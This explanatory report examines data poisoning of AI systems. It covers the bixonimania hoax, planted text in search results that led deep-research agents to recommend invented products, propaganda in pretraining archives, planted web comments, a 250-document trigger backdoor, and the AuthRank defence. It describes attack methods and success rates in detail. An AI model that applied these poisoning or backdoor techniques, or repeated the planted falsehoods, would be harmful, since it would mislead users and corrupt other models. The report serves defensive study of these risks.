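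By then at least one public collection of incidents had listed the claim. HackManac, which tracks cyberattacks, included the breach, then marked it as false and removed it, according to PC Gamer's *No honour among thieves as ChatGPT used to create fake leak*. Europcar thought ChatGPT had probably generated the data, but PC Gamer said the basis for this was unclear, and TechRadar's *Europcar denies data breach affecting 50 million customers* also questioned it. None of these reports mentions a model trained on the claim. The seller was apparently trying to get money from other criminals, so any effect on a threat feed was probably incidental.

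HackManac corrected its own list, but a pipeline that had already copied the entry would have needed to collect the correction too. A pipeline that only checks for new documents might miss it.

Checking a claim can take real work, even for a specialist. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people whether their details have appeared in a data breach. In August 2026, he used an AI assistant to help examine data from a claimed breach of the clothing company Carhartt. The assistant found 4 million email addresses ending in .edu and 3.9 million ending in .org, far too many for a clothing retailer. Hunt then looked at examples and was highly confident that the records he showed in *A cautionary tale about data breach claims verification and Carhartt* were fabricated. According to the assistant's analysis, they probably came from a standard tool for generating test data, so whoever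 first produced them may not have meant to deceive anyone.

Other hoaxes targeted the security industry more directly. In 2021, a ransomware group called Groove urged other criminals to attack the United States. OODA Loop's *Ransomware hoax spins disinformation in a new direction* describes a later claim that an established criminal, after months of planning, had invented the group to fool journalists and security companies. That account is disputed. If it is true, the falsehood spread mostly through the people who wrote about Groove.

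A report on a supposed ransomware group called La Piovra comes even closer to a planted document. *New Phone, Who Dis?*, a post by the threat intelligence company KELA, traces the report to a website with no other content. A self-described security researcher had published it there, and KELA found that he had copied most of the text from a real article on another security company's blog. A program that judges reports by their style and technical detail could easily accept it, because a professional wrote most of it. KELA doesn't name any system that accepted the report or any model trained on it.

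Attackers sometimes publish fake security research to target security researchers. Ranade and colleagues cite a campaign that Google discovered in January 2021, in which government-backed attackers set up fake accounts and blogs about software flaws. Pipelines that collect security blogs could have picked up those posts, whether or not the attackers intended it.

Publicly confirmed cases of someone deliberately poisoning a threat feed are rare, as Shafee and colleagues acknowledge, and the VirusTotal record is the closest example here. Few people may have tried. Criminals can already make money from a false breach claim without affecting any model, while Shafee and colleagues needed thousands of accepted fakes to seriously damage a classifier. But a successful attack could also stay hidden. A company would have to notice that its classifier had become worse, trace the decline to particular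 reports and show that someone had planted them. It would then have little commercial reason to tell its customers.

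## A fake disease planted in preprints

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and published blog posts and preprints about it. Nobody had used the word before, which made the false claim easier to trace. Within weeks, chatbots were describing the condition as real. The timing of the first answers fits retrieval better than training on the preprints, although some commentators have concluded that the preprints poisoned the chatbots' training data.

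### Two blog posts and two preprints

Osmanovic Thunström wanted an example to show her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how text on the web reaches a language model. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she invented a researcher and a university because she expected both to count as credible sources. Her team also mentioned the disease in two posts on the blogging site Medium. The disease supposedly came from the blue light of screens and caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids.

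| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT give answers about bixonimania |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article cites a bixonimania preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |

The team talked to doctors and patients about how to keep the experiment harmless, and filled the preprints with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". His university and its city do not exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one preprint states that the whole paper is invented. Tangermann noted in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* in April 2026 that the server had removed both preprints.

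The preprints still fooled at least one research team. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. When discussing the effect of screens, the researchers called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". The fake disease was useful to them because it seemed to explain a pattern in their data.

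Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, retracted the article 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree with the decision.

Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots treat the disease as better established. This is plausible, though she offers no measurements. A pipeline that scores sources by reputation, as Cisco's does, would probably rate a journal article above a preprint, and a firm that refused all preprints could still have collected the journal article. According to the blog aicentral, she blames such citations on researchers who let AI tools compile their references and don't check them. If that happened here, a model may have helped move the fake disease into a journal, where it could reach other models.

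### What the timing suggests

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on Nature's report, describes answers that three chatbots gave about bixonimania in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

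Some prompts named the disease, and the answers to these are weaker evidence because a language model will sometimes make up a plausible description of an unfamiliar term. Other prompts asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. A model is very unlikely to produce the word "bixonimania" by chance, so an answer that introduced it must have drawn on something the team wrote, directly or through another page.

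The first preprint appeared on April 26, and the second appeared after April. Unless all three chatbots answered in the last five days of the month, at least one answered before either preprint was available. The blog posts are the more likely source, and even the earliest was at most about six weeks old when the chatbots answered.

Six weeks is plenty of time for retrieval, which can use a page as soon as a search engine has indexed it, but very little for pretraining, because developers usually finish collecting the text for a large model months before they release it. A small pipeline like the one in Luxembourg could have trained on a blog post the day after it appeared, but nothing published about the case suggests the three companies were updating their chatbots that way. Copilot was also part of Bing, a search engine.

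Osmanovic Thunström's explanation emphasises training. In the interview, she starts from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and expects whatever enters it to come out again as information. She was surprised that no human filter had stopped the preprints. But she also recalls noticing "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the blogs and preprints, which is hard to explain if the text first had to be archived and then used to train a new model. She later mentions that chatbots take real-time information from the internet, so her account does not exclude retrieval.

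The conversations don't show whether the chatbot found the disease through search or learned it in training. When she described symptoms without naming the disease, the chatbot first brought up conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after ruling out other causes and hearing about time spent at a screen. A search engine could produce that pattern, because the planted pages would rank low for "red eyelids" and higher once the conversation mentioned blue light. A model that had learned a rare word from a few documents could behave much the same way.

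Retrieval would also help explain how the jokes went unnoticed. A search tool may pass along only a short extract, and an extract from the abstract would leave out the admission in the methods section. This is only a possibility, since nobody has published the text the chatbots received.

The source of later answers is less clear. Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American both describe chatbots suggesting the disease in 2025. By then, developers could have trained new models on pages from the spring of 2024, so the answers could have come from the weights, a search or both.

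Public records of the case tend to merge the two explanations. An AI system wrote the OECD's incident entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, which attributes the false information to the chatbots' "training data and response generation processes" together. The blog aicentral states as fact that training pipelines took in the preprints, but it also corrects a viral claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That number was OpenAI's estimate of daily health questions of all kinds.

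The same confusion surrounds claims that jailbreak text seeded online later affected released models. Some observers called this poisoned training data, but in at least one instance, described by The Stack, the model found the text with its live search tool.

### Evidence that would separate training from retrieval

The simplest test is to ask the same model the same question with search switched off. If "bixonimania" still appears in answers to prompts that never mention it, the model has learned the word. For prompts that do mention it, the tester needs a comparison, such as a second invented disease that nobody has written about online. If the model describes both with equal confidence, it is making things up. If it links only bixonimania to blue light, and the prompt did not mention screens or light, it has probably learned the claim.

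Search Atlas, which sells search optimisation software, ran a similar test with a recent news event. Models answered most questions about the event correctly while they could search the web, but did not reproduce those answers after the company turned search off. The result deserves some caution because the company has a commercial interest in how chatbots find pages, but it is what one would expect if reading a page leaves a model's weights unchanged.

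A tester learns much less with search left on, even if the chatbot cites a planted page. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers tested models without search on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require web research. One model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5 percent correctly from memory. A chatbot can therefore already have an answer in memory and use search only to find a page that agrees with it.

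A model whose training data ended before 16 March 2024 cannot have learned about bixonimania in training. If the data ended later, the model may have, and searching the data for the word would help show whether it did. Outsiders can run that search for a model with public training data, but not for the products in the experiment.

It is too late to run the test on a current chatbot. After Nature's report, several chatbots began answering questions about bixonimania correctly. Retrieval could have caused this almost at once, because searches now return articles about the hoax, although companies may also have added corrections by hand. Newer models may have learned from the same articles during training that the disease is fake. A tester would need an older model with unchanged weights, ideally one released between the preprints and the report.

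### Medical falsehoods in the training data

In controlled experiments, researchers avoid the problem by choosing the route in advance. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues put medical misinformation into The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They found that replacing only 0.001 percent of the tokens (words and word fragments) made models trained on the altered text more likely to repeat medical errors.

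In the vaccine version of the attack, false text made up one million of 100 billion tokens. It filled 2,000 articles, which the researchers generated for US$5, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the experiment, says the prompts were adversarial, so the figure does not show how often an ordinary patient would receive bad advice.

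The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical models, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark score would not have known whether it was poisoned.

Alber and colleagues altered the dataset themselves, so they did not test whether 2,000 false articles would survive collection and filtering. They also did not poison a commercial chatbot. According to the study's summary, they simulated an attack on The Pile, although NYU Langone, a medical centre whose researchers took part, says the work injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

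The attack's 0.001 percent share amounts to 2,000 articles, 500 times as many documents as Osmanovic Thunström's team published. It is hard to infer from this result whether four documents could teach a model about bixonimania. A large amount of accurate text contradicted the vaccine articles, while nothing online contradicted the claims about bixonimania. But a model may need to be trained on a new fact many times to learn it. Yamamoto and Kawahara gave theirs 200 paraphrases of every news article, and it still missed many of the questions.

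As a defence, Alber and colleagues compared models' answers with a knowledge graph of accepted relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful content. Its F1 score of 85.7 percent implies a precision of about 80 percent, so roughly one in five passages it flagged was harmless.

This kind of check works on the answer, so it can help whether a falsehood came from training or retrieval. It would probably have caught bixonimania, which no carefully maintained medical database should list. It would also flag a newly described real disease until someone added it to the database.

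### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested the other route in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent is a program that breaks a question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. The Cornell Tech team gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cryptocurrency. All three systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the answers.

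An attacker cannot know which searches an agent will run, but Zhang and colleagues found that the same pages kept turning up for different questions on a topic. Anyone can add to many of these pages, such as Reddit threads. For each topic and system, they picked the page of this kind that appeared most often and wrote a recommendation of about 13 words for an invented product or business.

They used software that ran between the agent and the search engine, and they never posted the text online. When a search returned the chosen page, the software added the 13 words to the page's extract, which was normally about 25 words long. Otherwise, it changed nothing.

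| System | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports naming the invented product, all runs | Reports naming it, when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The study's summary gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of reports that cite the planted text. Those figures match the last column, which counts mentions of the product only in runs that found the page. Over all runs, the attack succeeded 22 to 37 percent of the time.

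Reports named an invented product only when the agent had retrieved the altered page. The bixonimania case lacks this kind of evidence. GPT-4o-mini's weights stayed the same throughout, so the words added to the page must have caused the recommendations.

The attack also worked when agents read whole Reddit threads instead of extracts. Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of the threads, no more than 4 percent of the text the agents retrieved. Of the reports that drew on an altered thread, 30 to 53 percent named the product. When agents retrieved the page, they recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of cases, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

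A test closer to bixonimania used 460 questions about supplements with little or no good evidence behind them. One altered page led an agent to recommend a nonexistent compound in 46 answers, or 10 percent. The main limit was how often the agent found the page, which it retrieved for only 99 questions. Someone who invents a new word has an advantage, because a search for that word will find little except the planted pages.

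Running the attack on commercial products would have required publishing false text, which the researchers considered unethical, so they could only count citations. Pages that users can write or edit made up 12.1 percent of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but 0.4 percent in OpenAI's, so the risk may differ a lot between products.

People already try to influence these systems. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, the moderator of a forum on supplements and self-experimentation describes a thread apparently planted to promote an app, with bots writing some of the comments. Reddit replied that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years. Neither account measures whether such posts changed a chatbot's answers.

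This kind of text is hard to filter out. Zhang and colleagues tried a common filter that looks for unnatural wording, but the planted text was more fluent than ordinary users' posts, so the filter would have tended to discard those posts instead. Blocking eight sites with user-written content stopped the attack through those sites. The average quality score of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score captures what is lost when an agent can no longer read people's first-hand experience. The block would not have stopped the bixonimania preprints, because none of the eight sites was a preprint server.

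## Propaganda and web comments in pretraining archives

Pretraining also uses an intake pipeline, but a larger and slower one. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, which releases an archive of roughly 2 billion web pages about once a month. Developers extract the text, filter it heavily and train on what remains, often many months later. Researchers have found state propaganda in the archive and in filtered training data, along with signs that models have memorised some of it. Controlled experiments show that planted text can change a model during pretraining. No published study appears to have followed a planted page from a live website to a changed answer from a commercial model.

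### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish posts in bulk from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official sites. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, Nelly P. (2026) of the research group CheckFirst counted more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about an open model for European languages, says the network's main aim appears to be flooding training data rather than reaching human readers.

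Leaked documents give more direct evidence of intent by another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. The agency planned websites to influence search engines and chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, and the agency also planned a site resembling Wikipedia for Armenia. At least three such sites went online before the hosting company blocked them.

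*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, is an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them all easy for a crawler to find.

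Even 40,000 pages would be only 0.002 percent of one monthly crawl, but DFRLab expects them to "almost certainly skew" models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Such skew is more plausible for subjects and languages with little other text, though the audit did not test this.

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, had trained on archived propaganda. A base model has not been fine-tuned into an assistant, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model wrote the rest. They tested older material because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

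| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article about US "biolabs" in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 copies | Almost the whole article, word for word |
| RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing the test could find |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese PR firms | Pages with no article text | Nothing the test could find |
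| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, carried on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost the whole release, word for word |

The Glassbridge articles were missing from the archive because the sites load them with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. The network's operators apparently did not intend to keep their propaganda out.

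### Why an archived page may not reach a model

Each developer decides which Common Crawl pages to keep for training. Meta removes duplicates and low-quality pages before training, and may have removed the RRN pages at that stage. The RT result is strong evidence that Llama trained on the article, but Meta could have obtained the text from another site that copied it.

A model can fail a completion test on a text it was trained on, because it can learn a claim without memorising the wording. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false posts about Australian arson arrests, the models repeated the posts' figure of 183 less often as training went on, but still treated the number as large. The figure appeared in 22 of 48 replies early in training and 3 of 48 at the end, while wrong decisions that depended on the number of people charged rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

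A model that can recite an article will not necessarily present the article's claims as true. DFRLab does not report asking Llama whether the biolabs story was accurate.

Chatbots that repeat Russian claims may also be getting them from web search. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. GDI attributes this to the models finding those sites when they search.

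Filtered datasets give a better idea of what models train on than the raw archive does. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl, for state-funded or state-run media, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the proportion of those pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 percent.

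Li and colleagues used 2025 classifications for every year. With 2022 classifications, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent, so the trend does not depend on which of the two is used. They link the latest jump to independent publishers blocking web crawlers while controlled outlets mostly let them in. Propaganda can therefore become a larger share of the news in a dataset without anyone planting more of it. State media supplied 17.8 percent of all Uyghur-language pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets.

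Much state-written text also appears on sites with no obvious link to a government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese pages in CulturaX, another public dataset, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent. Only 12 percent of these came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the text in place. The developers of TildeOpen filtered Russian-language data by topic to keep out state propaganda, and believed they were the first to do so.

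Waight and colleagues also tested how such text affects a model by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 13B on scripted Chinese news, then giving it ordinary English fine-tuning. After 6,400 articles, when asked in Chinese, it gave more favourable answers about the Chinese government than the original model did in almost 80 percent of comparisons, where about 50 percent would mean no change. Other Chinese text also moved the answers in that direction, but less strongly.

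This is better evidence of changed opinions than a recited article. However, Llama 2 may have learned from the articles more easily than a commercial model would, because it had seen little Chinese text and the articles came at the end of pretraining. Waight and colleagues compare the process to data poisoning but note that it can happen without anyone intending to influence a model.

### From a web comment to a training set

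An attacker does not need to own a website, since many sites let strangers comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They replaced existing comments in saved Common Crawl pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset.

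The estimate has three parts:

1. **Comments on the page.** The researchers found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages.
2. **Text extraction.** Software reduces each page to its main text. This kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.
3. **Filtering.** Of the pages whose comments remained, 28.8 percent passed rules on matters such as length and repetition. Then 40.4 percent of the survivors passed an English-language filter, and 47.1 percent of the rest passed a quality filter. Together, the filters kept 5.5 percent.

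Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.15 percent.

Filtering removes most of the planted comments, but usually because of the page around them. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The filters score whole pages, so a false comment below a well-written article can pass because of the article's quality. Revising the comments with GPT-4.1 over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival rate.

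The 0.13 percent figure includes all the pages with no comments, which an attacker would skip. A successfully posted comment has about a 4 percent chance (0.719 × 0.055) of entering the dataset. To get 250 comments in, an attacker would need to look at about 186,000 random pages and post on about 6,300 of them, which automated software could do.

Poisoning through comments would be harder on real sites. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown of commenting software, only about 23 percent of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. Spam filters and moderators would remove some comments, and other developers may filter more strictly. A commenter also cannot easily predict when the crawler will visit, whereas an attacker can edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot.

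Advertisements were useless for this purpose. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because their content, like the Glassbridge articles, loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

### What planted comments did to small models

Graf and colleagues then pretrained models of five sizes on data containing planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested whether each model gave a new statement favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models preferred the promoted company 52 to 55 percent of the time. The table shows the increase in this rate, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples.

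| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poisoned, before | 0.001% poisoned, after | 0.1% poisoned, before | 0.1% poisoned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001 percent, the effect before fine-tuning grew with model size. One likely reason is that larger models were trained on more text, so the same rate meant more planted comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its poisoned share was 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of about 50 tokens each. If only 4 percent of posted comments survived, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 even at this low rate.

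Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the two largest, increases of 0.9 to 3.3 points remained across all the poisoning rates tested. Clean models of different sizes varied by about 5 points after fine-tuning, so increases this small may be chance. The comments in the table had user and assistant labels, which a filter could easily detect. Comments without labels worked about as well before fine-tuning but had no measurable effect on the largest model afterwards.

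These results are mildly reassuring, but even the largest model was very small by commercial standards. The test also compared the probabilities of prepared statements and did not measure what the models would tell a user who asked for advice.

### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

In the best-known work on poisoning at this stage, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that made them produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

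The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

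The success of a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the gibberish as "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the same number of poisoned examples would be enough for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety rules.

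DFRLab overstates the study's findings when it cites them as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large and capable models. A 13-billion-parameter model is small today, and the poisoned models behaved normally unless someone used the trigger.

The result is even weaker evidence about changing a model's beliefs. The trigger appears almost nowhere in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean data contradicts its link to gibberish. False claims about vaccines or Ukrainian laboratories, however, have to outweigh accurate text about the same subjects. They must also affect the model's answers to questions worded in many different ways, without a trigger.

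Adding documents does not necessarily make a model believe a claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and only 32 percent with 500. These documents were the whole training set, so ordinary text did not dilute them.

A claim about something new, such as the Fernpost flaw, is more like the backdoor because little other text competes with it. The 250-document result makes it more plausible that a modest number of planted pages could teach a model such a claim, but Souly and colleagues did not test claims of this kind.

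False claims are more likely than gibberish to survive when developers clean their data by having a language model rewrite web pages in better prose. In Graf and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents, while gibberish linked to a trigger survived in 1.2 percent. Rewriting would therefore remove most of the material for a backdoor like Souly and colleagues', but leave about two-thirds of the ordinary false claims.

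### Dilution in large and small training sets

The same 250 documents would make up 5 percent of a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples. An attacker would need about 1.5 million documents of the same length to make up even 1 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. Huang and colleagues reached that rate with 18 planted jailbreaks in a far smaller set. If only the rate mattered, pretraining would be almost immune to poisoning, and small intake pipelines would be in far more danger.

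Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Diluting poisoned data with ordinary data probably protects better against false beliefs than against backdoors.

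Small pipelines are still easier to poison in other ways. A comment on a random website is unlikely to reach a pretraining set, while a security firm's software searches for reports like the Fernpost advisory. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, clean fine-tuning after the poisoned pretraining removed most of the poison's effect. When a firm fine-tunes its assistant on the planted advisory, that may be the last training before release, with no clean training afterward to reduce the effect.

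Small pipelines are easier to repair, since a firm that kept its earlier model can often repeat a round of fine-tuning within hours. DFRLab calls a full retrain the only remedy for poisoned pretraining data, although the experiments here suggest that later training can at least weaken what a model learned from planted pages.

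## Checking where a report came from

A firm that wants to repair a poisoned model needs provenance records. A good record of the planted Fernpost advisory would answer three questions:

- Who published it? A month-old account on a vulnerability database, for example, and not Fernpost's makers.
- Has anyone changed it since? No, the text in the firm's dataset matches the text its software collected.
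- What did the firm make from it? 200 training examples and one detection rule.

None of the answers shows whether version 4.2 is safe. The advisory could be false even if it carries its author's real name and reached the firm unaltered, and an anonymous post could be true. Many systems therefore use the publisher's reputation as a rough guide to truth, as Cisco does with the credibility term in its priority formula.

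### A credibility score built from agreement

In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) calculate credibility from the documents themselves. They argue that checking the content often fails in threat intelligence because completely new threats are hard to verify and attackers can copy the style of real reports. Their method adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

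Threat reports rarely cite each other, and one report may cite another only to refute it. So a language model, Google's Gemma 2, infers the links. It compares two documents on similar topics and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues or builds on the earlier one. A link always runs from the later document to the earlier one and counts as support for it. The basic score α of document i is:

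αᵢ = (1 − β)/n + β · Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Wⱼ) · αⱼ

Here n is the number of documents and β is 0.85. The sum covers every document j that links to i, wⱼᵢ is the strength of that link, and Wⱼ is the total strength of all links from j. Each document starts with a small equal share and passes 85 percent of its score to the documents it links to.

The software then adjusts each document's score for its age and author. Once a document is older than a chosen period, it loses 1 percent of its score for each further month, so ten months past that point it keeps 90 percent. A document by a known author gets a bonus equal to the average score of that author's earlier documents. The software adds this bonus to the age-adjusted score, then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1.

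This invented example has three recent documents. Fernpost's makers publish a notice that version 4.3 fixes the flaw, then a follow-up with more detail. A stranger publishes the planted advisory, which lists version 4.2 as safe. Gemma links the follow-up to the notice but links neither to the advisory, which contradicts both. Each document starts with a score of (1 − 0.85)/3 = 0.05, and the notice gains 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 from the follow-up. The table is based on the assumption that an author with no earlier documents gets no bonus.

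| Document | Basic score | Author bonus | Total | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' notice | 0.0925 | 0 | 0.0925 | 0.46 |
| Makers' follow-up | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.1425 | 1 |
| Planted advisory | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The method ranks the three documents sensibly, but the follow-up ranks above the planted advisory only because of the author bonus. Without it, the two would tie for last, because no later document supports either of them. The scores are also easy to copy at this small scale. If the stranger posted a second article that built on the first, the two planted documents would get exactly the same scores as the makers' two.

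### Tests on planted documents

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on a version of MS MARCO, a public collection of questions and documents, with one to five planted documents per question. AuthRank improved answer accuracy by about 10 to 15 percent in most cases. The collection doesn't list dates or authors, so the age discount and the author bonus did not contribute to the improvement.

They then built a collection of about 300 excerpts from threat reports, news and reference pages. For each of five questions about well-known hacking groups, they planted ten passages that supported a false answer.

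| Question | Planted answer | Best genuine source | Best planted source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is CozyBear linked to? | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct (Russia) |
| What kind of organisation is FancyBear? | An independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct (state-sponsored) |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct (finance and cryptocurrency) |
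| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct (a criminal group) |

In the fourth case, the search found only planted passages, and the model declined to answer because none had a high score. This is a good outcome, since a system without the scores would have had only the false answer to use. But the five questions have long-established answers, so genuine sources have plenty of support. Jia and colleagues describe the cases as illustrative and too few for statistics.

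Another test was more like the Fernpost advisory. The researchers wrote a blog post in which an invented security executive said a web domain was harmless and advised readers to suppress alerts about it. In the scenario, an attacker had set up the domain for a future malware campaign. Without AuthRank, the system repeated that the domain was benign, based on that single post. With AuthRank, it ranked an unrelated genuine document first and answered that it did not know.

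### What changes when the score guards training data

All these tests involved retrieval, in which the system finds twice as many passages as it needs, keeps the half with the best scores and shows the model those scores. The model can then weigh sources against each other or decline to answer. An intake pipeline has to assess documents before anyone asks a question. It could discard low-scoring documents or give them less weight in training, but either way the finished model does not see the scores when it answers.

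Timing also matters more for training than for retrieval. If other reports contradict the Fernpost advisory next week, new scores can correct a retrieval system at once, but not a model that has already trained on the advisory. But a pipeline that trains less often can wait for more links to appear before it uses the score.

The attacker in the tests did not know that the score existed. An attacker who knew could publish accurate reports under one name for months, earn the author bonus and then publish a false report. Jia and colleagues list this attack, authority farming, among those they have yet to study, along with impersonating a trusted author. They suggest starting from a small set of verified authors or requiring several authors to agree. Treating Fernpost's makers as verified would probably settle the dispute over 4.2, but it would not settle a dispute about a program whose makers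 have said nothing.

Gemma is another weak point. It sometimes linked genuine documents to planted ones because the planted ones also contained true statements. The Fernpost advisory would risk the same mistake because it describes a real flaw accurately except for one number. An honest article published later could then appear to build on the advisory, which would gain some of the article's score. A hidden instruction in a document might also make Gemma report a strong link, although the researchers did not test this.

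### Two other filters for threat reports

Checking reputation before training is an older idea than AuthRank. The 2018 filter in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* assessed security posts on Reddit. Graduate students labelled a sample of posts as credible or not with the help of links to vulnerability records and established news sites, and the researchers kept the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough.

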